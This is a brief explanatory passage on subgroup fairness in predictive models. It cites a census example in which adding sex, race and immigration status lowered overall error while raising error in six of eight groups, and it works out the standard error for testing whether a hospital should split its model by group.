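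Overall error can fall even when error rises in most groups, as another census example from Monteiro Paes and colleagues shows. Adding sex, race and immigration status to a logistic regression reduced the overall error on 24,720 test records from 19.5% to 19.3%, but the measured error rose in six of the eight groups, by 0.3 to 2.8 percentage points. The largest group, with 14,939 people, was one of the two that improved.

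The hospital could more easily test whether splitting helps on average. Its 40 groups have 4,000 held-out patients in total, so if splitting changes whether the prediction is correct for 10% of patients, the average gain has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. An average gain of two points would be clear evidence for splitting, though some groups might still be worse off.
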